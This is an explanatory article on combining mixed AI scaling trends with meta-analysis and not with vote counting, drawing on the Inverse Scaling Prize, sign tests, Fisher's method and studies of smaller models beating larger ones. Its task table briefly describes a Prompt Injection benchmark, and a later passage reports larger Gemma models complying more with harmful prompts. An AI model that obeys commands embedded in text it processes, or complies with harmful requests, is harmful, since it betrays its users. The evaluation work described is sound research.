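# Combining mixed scaling trends across tasks with meta-analysis instead of vote counting

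## Scaling trends that point in opposite directions

Meta-analysis is a family of statistical methods for combining the results of separate studies. Researchers in education, psychology and medicine developed it for bodies of evidence that had grown too large and contradictory for a reader to summarise unaided. AI testing now has a similar problem. Developers release AI models in several sizes, and researchers test every size on the same tasks. Larger models do better on most tasks but worse on some. Summarising how size affects performance across fifty tasks requires a way to combine fifty trends, and counting how many tasks improve and how many get worse is a poor one.

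### Scale, tasks and trends

Researchers measure the scale, or size, of an AI model in several ways. They may count its parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. They may also use pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text, which falls as models grow. These measures can rank models differently. Google DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla has only 70 billion, but *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) lists slightly more training compute for Chinchilla, at 5.4 × 10²³ operations versus 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. Anyone who reports a trend with scale therefore has to state the measure.

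A task is a set of test questions that researchers score together, such as multiple-choice questions containing a negation or pictures with objects to count. The scaling trend on a task is how its score changes as scale increases. The slope of the trend is the change in score per tenfold increase in scale, and a positive slope means that performance or safety improves. A trend in which performance gets worse as scale increases is called inverse scaling.

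In Qwen3-VL, a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba that take in both images and text, larger versions scored lower on a counting task called CountBench. Accuracy was 88.4% with 2 billion parameters, 84.9% with 4 billion, and 80.5% with 8 billion. This is a drop of 7.9 percentage points over a fourfold increase in parameters. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is about six-tenths of a tenfold one, so the slope is roughly −13 percentage points per tenfold increase. Three data points from one family are weak evidence for a general trend.

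The developers published those scores without remarking on them. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) pointed them out in *On the Limits of Scale* and looked for similar cases. They tested 19 AI models from four families on eight standard benchmarks of image understanding, with 29,386 questions for each model. On most benchmarks, the largest model in a family came first or close to it. But when they divided the benchmarks into subtasks and compared every pair of sizes within a family, the smaller model led by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). For example, on 71 questions about basic economic principles, the version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters beat the version with 27 billion by 39 percentage points. Performance can therefore improve with size overall and still fall sharply on some subtasks, so such results need a careful summary.

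### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Researchers had reported scattered examples of inverse scaling before 2022. Larger AI models had given fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and had shown more bias on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The first organised attempt to collect such tasks was the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest run by researchers at New York University, the research organisation FAR AI and elsewhere from 27 June to 27 October 2022. In *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)*, the organisers explained that they wanted these tasks because a flaw in the training objective or training data will show up as a trend that worsens with scale, since better training also makes an AI model better at the flawed behaviour. In their call for entries, ACL's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, they added that if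 inverse scaling proved very hard to find, that would be some evidence that growth was not about to make language models noticeably worse.

Each entrant wrote a dataset of at least 300 test items, each pairing a text for the AI model to complete with the correct answer. Entrants tested their datasets on several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and submitted them with a plot of the trend and an argument for why poor performance would matter. Because entrants could tune a dataset to the quirks of GPT-3, knowingly or not, the organisers also ran the entries on AI models that entrants could not access: a series from Anthropic (1.6 million to 51.5 billion parameters), Gopher (44 million to 280 billion) and Chinchilla (400 million to 70 billion). They added the public GPT-2 and OPT series, and several versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions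 or to please human raters. Training compute across the whole set ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The 2023 paper also includes results for Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4, which arrived after the contest had closed.

A panel of reviewers scored each entry from 1 to 5 on six criteria: how clear the decline was, how harmful the failure could be, how much it taught about where language models fail, how novel the task was, how surprising the decline was, and how well the examples covered the task. To win a prize, a task had to show an approximately steady decline on the public AI models and some decline on the private ones. Crowd workers also checked the answers because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, anyone can produce inverse scaling by swapping the "true" and "false" labels on easy questions. On all eleven winning tasks, the workers agreed with at least 98% of the sampled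 labels.

The two rounds drew 50 and 49 submissions. Entrants could revise a first-round task and enter it again, which probably explains why the organisers' post on the winners, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, reports "over 80 unique submissions". The organisers awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000, one more than planned, but did not award the five second prizes of $20,000 or the grand prize of $100,000. Many entries showed inverse scaling, but the organisers judged that they did not convincingly demonstrate that the failure would have serious real-world consequences.

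| Winning task | What the AI model has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | 7,344 |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word from the famous one | 936 |
| Redefine | Use a symbol or word under a new definition | 1,244 |
| Prompt Injection | Repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying commands inside them | 1,000 |
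| Modus Tollens | Recognise that "if P then Q; not Q; therefore not P" is valid | 1,236 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break off a repeating pattern on instruction | 1,428 |
| NeQA | Answer multiple-choice questions that contain an added "not" | 300 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures and not to decimal places | 20,897 |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that would help to answer a question | 1,824 |
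| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and not by how it turned out | 315 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that nearly all share one answer | 1,000 |

The eleven trends differ more than their common label suggests. Accuracy on Memo Trap fell with scale in nearly every series. On Modus Tollens it fell from near 100% to near zero, partly because the right answer is always "Yes", so an AI model that leans towards one answer gets everything right or everything wrong. On Repetitive Algebra, GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's series got worse while PaLM got better. Performance on Prompt Injection improved up to about 10²¹ operations and then declined. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that on PaLM, with up to 540 billion parameters, performance fell and then recovered on six of the eleven tasks and improved throughout on one.

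The AI models in the contest are now several generations old. The contest showed that inverse scaling occurs on tasks that people find easy, and in models from different developers. It could not show how common inverse scaling is, because the organisers had asked for tasks on which larger models do worse.

### Tasks in the place of studies

The education researcher Gene Glass introduced the word "meta-analysis" in his 1976 presidential address to the American Educational Research Association, published as *Primary, secondary and meta-analysis of research* (1976). He was responding to the difficulty of summarizing mixed findings. In a later essay, *Understanding Meta-Analyses* (2022), he recalls that by the late 1970s a reviewer of the research on class size faced a hundred studies, and that the typical review had become a long list of positive and negative findings followed by a call for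 more research.

His remedy first converts every study's result to a common unit, the effect size. Suppose women average 550 and men 500 on one verbal test with a standard deviation of 100, and 21.5 and 19.0 on another with a standard deviation of 5. The raw gaps are 50 points and 2.5 points, but dividing each by its test's standard deviation gives 0.50 for both. Scaling results also need a common unit, because tasks are scored differently. Accuracy is available for ten of the eleven prize tasks but not for Prompt Injection, which yields only a loss, so the eleven trends do not share a unit. The natural effect size for a task is its slope, in units comparable across tasks.

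Each effect size also needs a standard error, the expected size of the chance error in it. In the comparisons by Saxena and colleagues, a lead of five questions is a gap of 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions, but less than half a point on one with 1,109. The 25-point gap is more striking, but chance could produce a gap that large much more easily on 20 questions than on 1,109.

Once every study has an effect size and a standard error, the combining is simple. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook that the medical-review organisation Cochrane publishes, describe most methods as variations on a weighted average:

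pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the effect size of study i, SEᵢ is its standard error and wᵢ is its weight. A study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. These weights make the pooled estimate as precise as possible if all the studies estimate the same quantity. If they estimate different but related quantities, as tasks with rising and falling trends surely do, the weights also have to account for those differences.

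It is fair to ask whether tasks as different as rounding numbers and handling negation belong in one average. Critics of meta-analysis have raised this objection from the start, usually as a complaint about comparing apples and oranges. Glass replies that "comparing apples to apples is trivial", since two studies that were the same in every respect would show the same result. If smaller classes help in algebra, geometry and American history, we learn something about class size, though a reader who cares only about mathematics may want to set the history study aside. This argument seems right, but it only supports averaging mixed tasks to answer a general question about growth, and the average doesn't help a reader who wants to know about negation.

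Treating tasks like the studies in a meta-analysis raises other problems that are harder to dismiss. The size of an AI model isn't assigned at random, as treatment is in a clinical trial. AI models in the same family may also differ in their training data, later fine-tuning or image processing, so a slope describes the trend across those models, not the effect of size alone. Researchers also run the same few AI models on every task, whereas separate trials usually recruit different patients, so one unusual AI model can shift many slopes together.

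Tasks are also less clearly defined units than trials, because benchmark designers choose where one task ends and another begins. Saxena and colleagues used the benchmarks' own category labels, which gave them 5 subtasks for the 1,000 questions of MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, and 132 for 1,050 questions from MMMU, which covers university subjects. If an analyst gave every subtask equal weight, the university questions would count about 26 times as much as the mathematics questions, though there are nearly as many of each.

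### Four questions for a pooled analysis

"What happens to performance as AI models grow?" can mean at least four things. One is the average trend, which is the mean slope over these tasks and others like them. Another is the spread, or how much the true slopes of individual tasks differ from that mean, beyond chance error. A third is how often tasks get worse, which matters to someone worried about regressions. A fourth is which tasks get worse and whether they have anything in common, which matters to someone with a particular use in mind.

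Two sets of tasks can have the same average scaling trend but very different shares of tasks that get worse with scale. Suppose the mean slope is a gain of 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the true slopes follow a normal distribution around it. If their standard deviation is 2 points, fewer than one task in a hundred gets worse with scale. If it is 10 points, about three in ten do.

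Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, made this point with two sets of data. One held eight real trials of human albumin in critically ill patients, whose results varied no more than expected by chance. They made up the other, which held 80 studies with effects that differed widely in size and direction. The standard analysis gave the same mean and standard error for both. They complain that readers often take that mean for "the overall effect", when it is an incomplete summary. They would put at least as much emphasis on the spread of the effects, and they consider a prediction for a new, comparable study potentially the most useful result.

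*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) objects that a standard deviation alone does not show whether effects range from a small benefit to a large one or from harm to benefit. It recommends reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies that would show a relevant benefit or harm. For scaling, this becomes the expected proportion of comparable tasks with a negative slope. Higgins and colleagues treat studies as comparable when the analyst judges, before seeing the results, that nothing known about the studies indicates which effects will be larger. That judgement may be reasonable for a set of ordinary benchmark tasks, but it would not be for a set that also included winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize.

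Most people would like to know which tasks get worse, and this is the hardest of the four questions to answer from pooled data. McKenzie and colleagues sorted their eleven winning tasks by proposed cause, but a proposed cause is a hypothesis until someone tests it on a fair number of tasks that vary in the relevant respect. Medical reviewers face a similar shortage. According to Deeks and colleagues, most Cochrane reviews contain too few studies for a reliable investigation of why results differ.

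## Counting tasks, and why the count misleads

Counting how many tasks improve and how many get worse is a form of vote counting, a term from research synthesis. The result depends on the rule for classifying each task, and Cochrane's handbook for medical reviewers accepts only one of the three kinds of rule it discusses.

### Three rules for counting

Under the conventional rule, the analyst sorts results into significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant, and takes the largest category as the overall finding. A result is significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no true trend, is below a threshold, usually 0.05. Bushman and Wang (2009), in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, agree with the many authors who consider this procedure crude, flawed and worthless.

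McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call vote counting based on statistical significance unacceptable in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, the Cochrane handbook chapter on alternatives to meta-analysis. Their main reason is that it treats a study too small to detect an effect as evidence against one. Suppose accuracy rises by the same amount on a task with 100 questions and on one with 2,000. The trend may be significant only on the longer task, and the count then records one improvement and one failure to improve, although the two estimates are identical.

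A count by direction ignores significance and sorts tasks only by whether their estimated slope is positive or negative. McKenzie and Brennan accept this method when the available results include little more than a direction, but they point out that it doesn't measure the size of the effects or account for the size of the studies. If nine tasks gain 1 percentage point each and a tenth loses 20, the count is nine gains to one loss, but the average change is a loss of 1.1 points.

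The last kind of rule is one that reviewers devise themselves, typically by combining direction, significance and size. McKenzie and Brennan cite a review of training for doctors that used significance where a study reported it and otherwise counted any effect above 10% as beneficial or detrimental. They consider such rules unacceptable too, because the cut-offs differ between reviews and the rules perform poorly. If reviewers don't describe their rule, readers can't tell what they counted, but even a detailed description may give the rule only "a veneer of legitimacy".

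People also count votes without meaning to. McKenzie and Brennan give the examples "most studies found" and "3 of 10 studies showed improvement", which summarise results by a rule the writer never states. "Performance improved with scale on most tasks" has the same problem.

### How adding tasks can make the count worse

The strongest argument against counting significant results concerns statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real trend. Suppose that every task in a set truly improves with scale, that each task's test has 30% power, and that an analyst concludes that performance improves if more than half of the tasks show significant improvement. With 10 tasks, at least six must be significant, which has a probability of 4.7% under the binomial distribution. With 20 tasks, at least 11 must be significant, and the probability falls to 1.7%, so doubling the number of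 tasks makes the analyst less likely to reach the right conclusion.

As tasks accumulate, the share of significant results settles near the power of the tests, here 30%, so it becomes less and less likely to exceed half. If the power were 70%, the same rule would become more reliable as tasks were added. The statisticians Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin described this failure in the 1980s. Viechtbauer, in *An introduction to meta-analysis*, summarises their result as showing that when power is low, vote counting fails to find a true effect as the number of studies grows without limit. McKenzie and Brennan cite a later version of the result, published by Hedges and Jack Vevea in 1998, in which the power of conventional vote counting tends to zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effects at least moderate.

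Pooling the slopes detects a shared trend much more reliably from the same data. A two-sided test at the 5% level has 30% power when the true slope is about 1.44 times its standard error. If ten tasks share that slope and standard error, and their chance errors are independent, the average of the ten estimates has a standard error √10 times smaller. The true slope is then about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the same test applied to the average detects it more than 99% of the time. The table extends the calculation and adds the sign test, which uses only the direction of each slope.

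| Number of tasks, all truly improving | More than half significantly better | Sign test on directions | Test of the pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 0% | 89% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 83% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 1.7% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well pooling works, because real tasks have different slopes and researchers usually test the same AI models on all of them. But counting tasks would mislead even without those simplifications, because it treats a non-significant result as a vote against improvement.

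Power of 30% is realistic. Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos (2017), in *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research*, surveyed 12,065 effect sizes from 200 meta-analyses in psychology. Typical power was about 36%, and only about 8% of studies reached the 80% that psychologists conventionally regard as adequate. Comparisons on AI benchmark subtasks can have equally low power. Suppose a subtask has 100 questions and true accuracy rises from 65% to 74% between two sizes of an AI model. If the two models' errors are unrelated, a comparison of their scores has about 28% power. A test that pairs the answers question by question will often have more power, but many subtasks have far fewer than 100 questions.

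### The sign test

The sign test turns a count by direction into a formal test. If no task has a true trend, each estimated slope is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of positive slopes is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. The test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. McKenzie and Brennan illustrate it with invented data on mothers' satisfaction with midwife-led care, in which 10 of 12 studies favour that care and the two-sided p-value is 0.039. The share of favourable results is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95%, so the proportion is very uncertain even when a dozen studies split this unevenly.

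With few studies, the test can rarely detect an effect. Five tasks that all improve give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so the table shows no chance of success in that row. *The effect direction plot revisited* (Hilton Boon and Thomson, 2020) applied the test to a Cochrane review of whether warmer, more energy-efficient housing improves health. All nine studies with a clear result on housing conditions found an improvement (p = 0.0039). For general health, five of six did (p = 0.22).

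The sign test also cannot use results without a clear direction. In their example, four of the ten studies on respiratory health had mixed or unclear results and were excluded. Hilton Boon and Thomson imagine a review of 20 studies with 11 conflicting results, 8 positive and 1 negative. The test would use only the last nine and give p = 0.039. Scaling trends present the same problem when performance falls and then recovers, as it did on six of the Inverse Scaling Prize's eleven tasks when Wei and colleagues tested PaLM. An analyst has to drop such tasks or decide which part of the curve to count. Hilton Boon and Thomson also advise against the test where reviewers suspect publication bias, and a contest that solicits declining trends raises a similar concern.

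Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, objects that the binomial distribution behind the test requires every study to have the same chance of a positive estimate. If every true effect is zero, that chance is one half in every study. Otherwise it depends on the study's true effect and sample size. In the simplest case it is Φ(√N · δ), where N is the sample size, δ is the true effect in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The test's null hypothesis is therefore that every effect is zero, which is much stronger than the hypothesis that positive and negative effects are equally common.

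The difference matters when effects point both ways. Nikolakopoulos considers twelve studies. Ten have a true benefit so weak that each has only a 55% chance of a positive estimate, and two have a true harm so strong that each has only a 5% chance. Most of the true effects are beneficial, yet the sign test is five times as likely to favour harm (2.5%) as benefit (0.5%). With seven weak benefits and five strong harms, the probabilities are 12.6% for harm and less than 0.1% for benefit. He concedes that these cases are extreme and that one might question whether the average effect in them is beneficial at all. They still matter for scaling results, because inverse scaling is interesting in much the same situation, where many tasks improve slightly and a few decline steeply.

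### Fisher's method for combining p-values

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a method that uses more of each result than its direction. For k independent tests with p-values p₁ to pₖ, the analyst calculates

X² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If there is no true effect in any test, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Then −2 ln p exceeds x when p is below e^(−x/2), which happens with probability e^(−x/2). That is the upper tail of a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The sum of k independent terms has a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and a total far above 2k is evidence against the hypothesis of no effect anywhere.

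Viechtbauer gives an example with three correlation studies of 50 participants each, whose p-values are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. Fisher's method gives a total of 15.28 on 6 degrees of freedom and a combined p-value of 0.018, slightly lower than the lowest of the three. These p-values are two-sided, so they don't show whether each correlation is positive or negative. McKenzie and Brennan recommend one-sided p-values that all test the same direction, since otherwise a strong improvement and a strong decline would both lower the combined p-value.

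A significant total shows that at least one of the tests has a true effect. Viechtbauer calls the null hypothesis that none of them does "fairly uninteresting". For example, nine of ten tasks might have an estimated slope of exactly zero, and therefore a one-sided p-value of 0.5, while the tenth has a p-value of 0.00001. The total is then 35.5 on 20 degrees of freedom, which gives a combined p-value of 0.018, even though nearly all the evidence comes from one task. A p-value also depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the study, so a tiny slope on an enormous task can contribute as much as a steep slope on a small one.

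In McKenzie and Brennan's midwifery data, thirteen p-values give a total of 82.3 on 26 degrees of freedom, which is very strong evidence of a benefit in at least one study. But when they keep only the three studies with a low risk of bias, the combined p-value rises to 0.314.

For scaling, though, the uninteresting hypothesis is sometimes relevant, because someone may want to know whether performance on any task gets worse with scale. They can test this by combining one-sided p-values for decline. They can also combine one-sided p-values for improvement, and both results may be significant for the same set of tasks, since some can improve while others decline. Neither result would show which trend is more common or larger. The p-values also would not be independent if the same AI models were tested on every task.

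### When a count is the best available

The choice among these methods depends mostly on what the original researchers reported. The table follows McKenzie and Brennan's comparison.

| Method | Question it addresses | What each result must include |
|---|---|---|
| Count by direction, with a sign test | Is there any evidence of an effect? | Direction |
| Fisher's method | Is there an effect in at least one study? | Direction and exact p-value |
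| Median and range of the estimates | How are the observed effects distributed? | Effect size |
| Meta-analysis | What is the average effect, and what changes it? | Effect size and standard error |

Bushman and Wang recommend using effect sizes for every study that reports enough information to calculate one, and counts only for the rest. An analyst should rely on counts alone only if no study allows an effect size. If some do, the analyst can combine the two kinds of estimate into a more precise one.

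In AI testing, the direction of a trend should rarely be the only information available, because the people who run a benchmark usually have every answer to every question and can use them to calculate a slope and a standard error. A count is useful when a developer publishes a chart without numbers, or says that a larger version did worse on some test but gives no figures. If slopes are available without standard errors, a median slope with its quartiles is more informative than a count, although it too gives a 20-question task as much weight as a 2,000-question one.

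### The share of tasks that scale predictably

Research on scaling often counts tasks, sometimes under another name. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) describes itself as a meta-analysis, but its main result is the share of tasks that showed smooth, predictable improvement. Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted performance against pretraining loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, and found such improvement on 18 (39%).

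Predictable here means that the results lie close to a simple curve, for example

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where y is performance on the task, x is a measure of the AI model's error in predicting text held back from training, and a, b and c are constants that the researcher estimates. Such a curve becomes a straight line after a transformation of x, and a researcher can extend it from small AI models to large ones. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. Performance on some got worse with scale (inverse), and on others it changed direction (nonmonotonic), improved erratically (noisy), showed no clear pattern (trendless) or improved along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extend (breakthrough).

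They plot every task in each group but give no numerical cut-off for how close a fit has to be. Another analyst could reasonably move a borderline task from noisy to predictable, so this is a home-made rule in the handbook's sense. The share is also imprecise. If the 46 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the proportion would be about 26% to 54%.

The share of predictable tasks is useful to developers who test small AI models to forecast what large ones will do, and who want to know how often extrapolation works. Reliable extrapolation requires a close fit to the existing points, so 39% is discouraging. But the share doesn't measure the size of the trends. Two sets of tasks could each contain 39% predictable ones, while average gains per tenfold increase in training compute were 1 point in one set and 20 points in the other. The other 61% didn't necessarily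 get worse either, since the noisy and breakthrough groups consist of tasks on which performance improves.

A task's category can also change with the test conditions. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's study and in one by Ian Magnusson and colleagues. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, was nonmonotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's, and the two versions had different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in Magnusson's results because the AI models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was clearer over Gadre's wider range. This is the problem of low power again, since "no trend" may only mean that the test was unlikely to detect one. Reporting a slope with its standard error would have exposed the problem, because the narrow range would have produced a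 large standard error.

Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies may share biases they missed, and that better measurement and fitting methods might make scaling more reliable. Their result shows that predictable scaling cannot be taken for granted.

### Smaller AI models that beat larger ones

Saxena and colleagues documented their count better in their study of image-reading AI models, with enough detail to show how much the answer depends on the counting rule. Their 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons are based on a net lead of five questions, which is the number of questions that only the smaller model got right minus the number that only the larger one got right. They counted only subtasks with at least 20 questions.

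A net lead of 5 means 0.45 percentage points on a subtask with 1,109 questions but 25 points on one with 20. The strength of the evidence also varies, as two flagged cases with that lead show. On diagrams about photosynthesis, the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL, a Chinese family of AI models, got five questions right that the 30-billion version got wrong, and the reverse never happened. On surveying and mapping, Qwen's 4-billion version got 54 questions right that its 30-billion version got wrong, and the reverse happened 49 times. If the models in each pair were equally good, the chance of a net lead of at least 5 would be about 3% for photosynthesis and about 35% for surveying.

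Those probabilities come from McNemar's exact test, a sign test on the questions that only one of the two AI models answered correctly. Saxena and colleagues ran it on all 375 cases, and 133 were significant at the 5% level. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, here to 5%. Correcting over the 375 flagged cases left 54 significant. But they had picked those cases because the smaller model was ahead, so it is more appropriate to correct over all 10,434 comparisons, which left 16. In each of those 16, the smaller model had a net lead of at least 16 questions.

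| Rule for counting a comparison against the larger AI model | Number | Share of 10,434 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger AI model level or behind | about 2,630 | 25.2% |
| Smaller ahead by at least 5 questions | 375 | 3.6% |
| Smaller ahead by at least 10 questions | 132 | 1.3% |
| Smaller significantly better, uncorrected | 133 | 1.3% |
| Smaller significantly better, corrected over all comparisons | 16 | 0.15% |

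The share of comparisons unfavourable to the larger AI model ranges from a quarter to less than one in 500 depending on how they are counted, even though the data are the same. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons, and in 5,000 comparisons it led by at least 5 questions. After the same correction across all comparisons, 2,478 significantly favoured the larger model, about 155 times as many as significantly favoured the smaller one.

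The number of true reversals could be much larger than the 16 that remain significant after correction for ten thousand tests. Many of the subtasks are short, so their tests have low power, and the correction lowers it further. Low power also makes significance counts unreliable for improvements. Saxena and colleagues call their p-values exploratory because they selected the cases from the data they then tested and because the comparisons overlap.

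InternVL has eight sizes, which form 28 pairs, and across 222 subtasks that makes 6,216 comparisons, well over half of the total. Each size appears in seven of those pairs, so one weak model can produce several cases of inverse scaling. On Forensic Detection, where the task is to pick out the real photograph among four images, InternVL's 30-billion version lost to five smaller ones, and the count treats this as five instances of inverse scaling. Three of those results are among the ten largest net leads in the study. When Saxena and colleagues repeated the test, the 2-billion version scored 23.5% and the 30-billion version 2.3%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the smaller model did no better than chance, and the larger model's score is so low that it probably reflects some systematic error and not just less skill.

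Most of the reversals also disappear when the smallest AI model in a family is compared with the largest. Saxena and colleagues made this comparison in the three families with more than two sizes, and the smaller model led by at least 5 questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons (four in Qwen, five in Gemma and none in InternVL). More than half of the 375 cases involve neighbouring sizes. On 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL's accuracy from the smallest version to the largest was 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%. This subtask supplied six cases, five of them because the largest version did poorly, even though the smallest and largest versions tied. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of around 9 points. Such sharp ups and downs are evidence about particular AI models more than about the effect of size.

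Some of the reversals look robust. Thirteen subtasks produced cases in at least three of the four families, and one, which includes judging a camera's direction of movement from two video frames, did so in all four. A single badly trained model is a less likely explanation for these, although a family with 28 pairs has many chances to produce a case. Under a stricter threshold of 10 questions, only four of the thirteen still appeared in three families. Saxena and colleagues also changed the order of the answer options for six of the strongest cases, and the smaller model stayed ahead in every run. But even with the original order, repeating the test on different hardware changed the net lead by up to 11 questions, more than twice the threshold for flagging a case.

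They also checked whether the count depended on how they measured size. Some of the AI models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters on each piece of text. Qwen's 30-billion-parameter version uses 3 billion at a time, so it is arguably smaller than the 8-billion version that sometimes outperforms it. When they restricted the analysis to pairs in which the larger model uses at least twice as many parameters at a time, 239 cases remained in 8,214 comparisons (2.9%). Eleven of the thirteen repeated subtasks also remained.

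Instructions mattered more. The original prompts asked for a short answer. When Saxena and colleagues asked both AI models to reason step by step, only 96 of the 375 cases still met the threshold, and in 101 the larger model led by at least 5 questions. The leads would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway, because the cases had been selected for a large lead under the original prompts. The smaller models also lost accuracy in 251 cases, so gains by the larger models explain only part of the change.

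Saxena and colleagues describe their results as regressions among released AI models, not as effects of parameter count, and they ask readers to treat the counts and rates as descriptive. In 104 of the cases, the two AI models differ in the grade of their image-processing component as well as in size, and larger versions may have been trained on more of the benchmark questions. The evidence supports their advice to test candidate AI models on the task one needs. It is much weaker support for any general statement about how often growth makes performance worse, because the 3.6% depends on a threshold of five questions and on comparisons that share AI models.

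## Turning each task's results into a slope with a standard error

A pooled analysis needs a slope and a standard error from each task, and ordinary linear regression gives both. Before fitting the line, the analyst has to choose a scale variable, a direction and a unit, and these choices can change the result considerably.

### Choosing a scale and a direction

Parameters and training compute usually rise together within a family of AI models, but not always in proportion. For *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues tested versions of PaLM with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The three larger versions were trained on 780 billion tokens (words and fragments of words), and the smallest on only 40 billion. From the smallest to the largest, parameters rise 540-fold and compute more than 10,000-fold. On Hindsight Neglect, the task about judging bets, a line through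 the four results is half as steep against compute as against parameters. Either measure is defensible, but every slope in a pooled analysis has to use the same one. Pretraining loss is more awkward to use because it falls as AI models improve and has no natural tenfold step, so a slope against loss needs a reversed sign and its own unit.

A regression can also separate the effect of an AI model's size from that of the amount of text it was trained on. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight sizes of Pythia, an openly released model family, at eight points during training on ten of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. For each task, they regressed accuracy on the logarithm of parameters, the logarithm of training tokens and the interaction of the two. Accuracy fell with both parameters and training tokens on five of the twelve tasks.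 It rose with both on Resisting Correction, although that task had won a prize for inverse scaling.

Michaelov and Bergen put all their variables on a standardised scale, so their coefficients show how consistent a trend is but give little information about how steep it is. An analyst would have to convert the coefficients before pooling them. The 64 data points per task also come from only eight training runs, which probably makes the p-values too small.

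The direction of each slope needs the same care, because one behaviour can be good on one task and bad on another. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that writes new test prompts on demand for safety, privacy and related topics. On harmless questions that sound slightly dangerous, Google's Gemma 3 gave a real answer 96.3% of the time with 1 billion parameters and 99.7% with 27 billion. This is an improvement, since refusing such questions is a fault. The larger version also complied more often with harmful prompts, which is a worse result. If the analyst recorded the compliance rate for both tasks, the two slopes would have the same sign and their average would be meaningless. The analyst therefore reverses the sign of any slope for errors, losses or unsafe answers, so that a positive slope always means improvement.

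### From accuracy to log-odds

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a trend in percentage points flattens near either limit. Log-odds have no such limits. If p is the share of correct answers,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Accuracies of 10%, 50% and 90% have log-odds of −2.20, 0 and 2.20. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds takes accuracy from 50% to 62.2%, from 90% to 93.7%, or from 98% to 98.8%. The first of these gains is more than 15 times the last in percentage points, but all three multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Log-odds are usually fairer than percentage points for comparing tasks that start at very different accuracies.

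Log-odds are infinite when accuracy is 0% or 100%. PaLM's accuracy on Modus Tollens, from the smallest version to the largest, was 100%, 0%, 57.7% and 76.0%. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both correct and wrong answers. A perfect score on the task's 1,236 questions then has log-odds of 7.8, but a perfect score on 100 questions would have log-odds of 5.3, so the slope depends on the number of questions.

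Very low scores cause a related problem. On Pattern Match Suppression, PaLM scored 4.8% with 1 billion parameters and 0% with 8 billion. After the same repair, this drop of under 5 percentage points becomes a drop of about 5 in log-odds, as large as a fall from 92% to 8%, though few readers would consider the two equally serious. The standard error of a log-odds is large near 0% or 100%, which gives such results less weight, but the raw accuracies are still worth checking.

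Guessing sets another floor on accuracy in multiple-choice tasks, and converting accuracy to log-odds doesn't correct for it. Suppose an AI model knows some of the answers on a two-choice task and guesses the rest. If the share it knows rises from 0% to 10%, its accuracy rises from 50% to 55% and its log-odds rise by 0.20. But if the share rises from 80% to 90%, its accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and its log-odds rise by 0.75.

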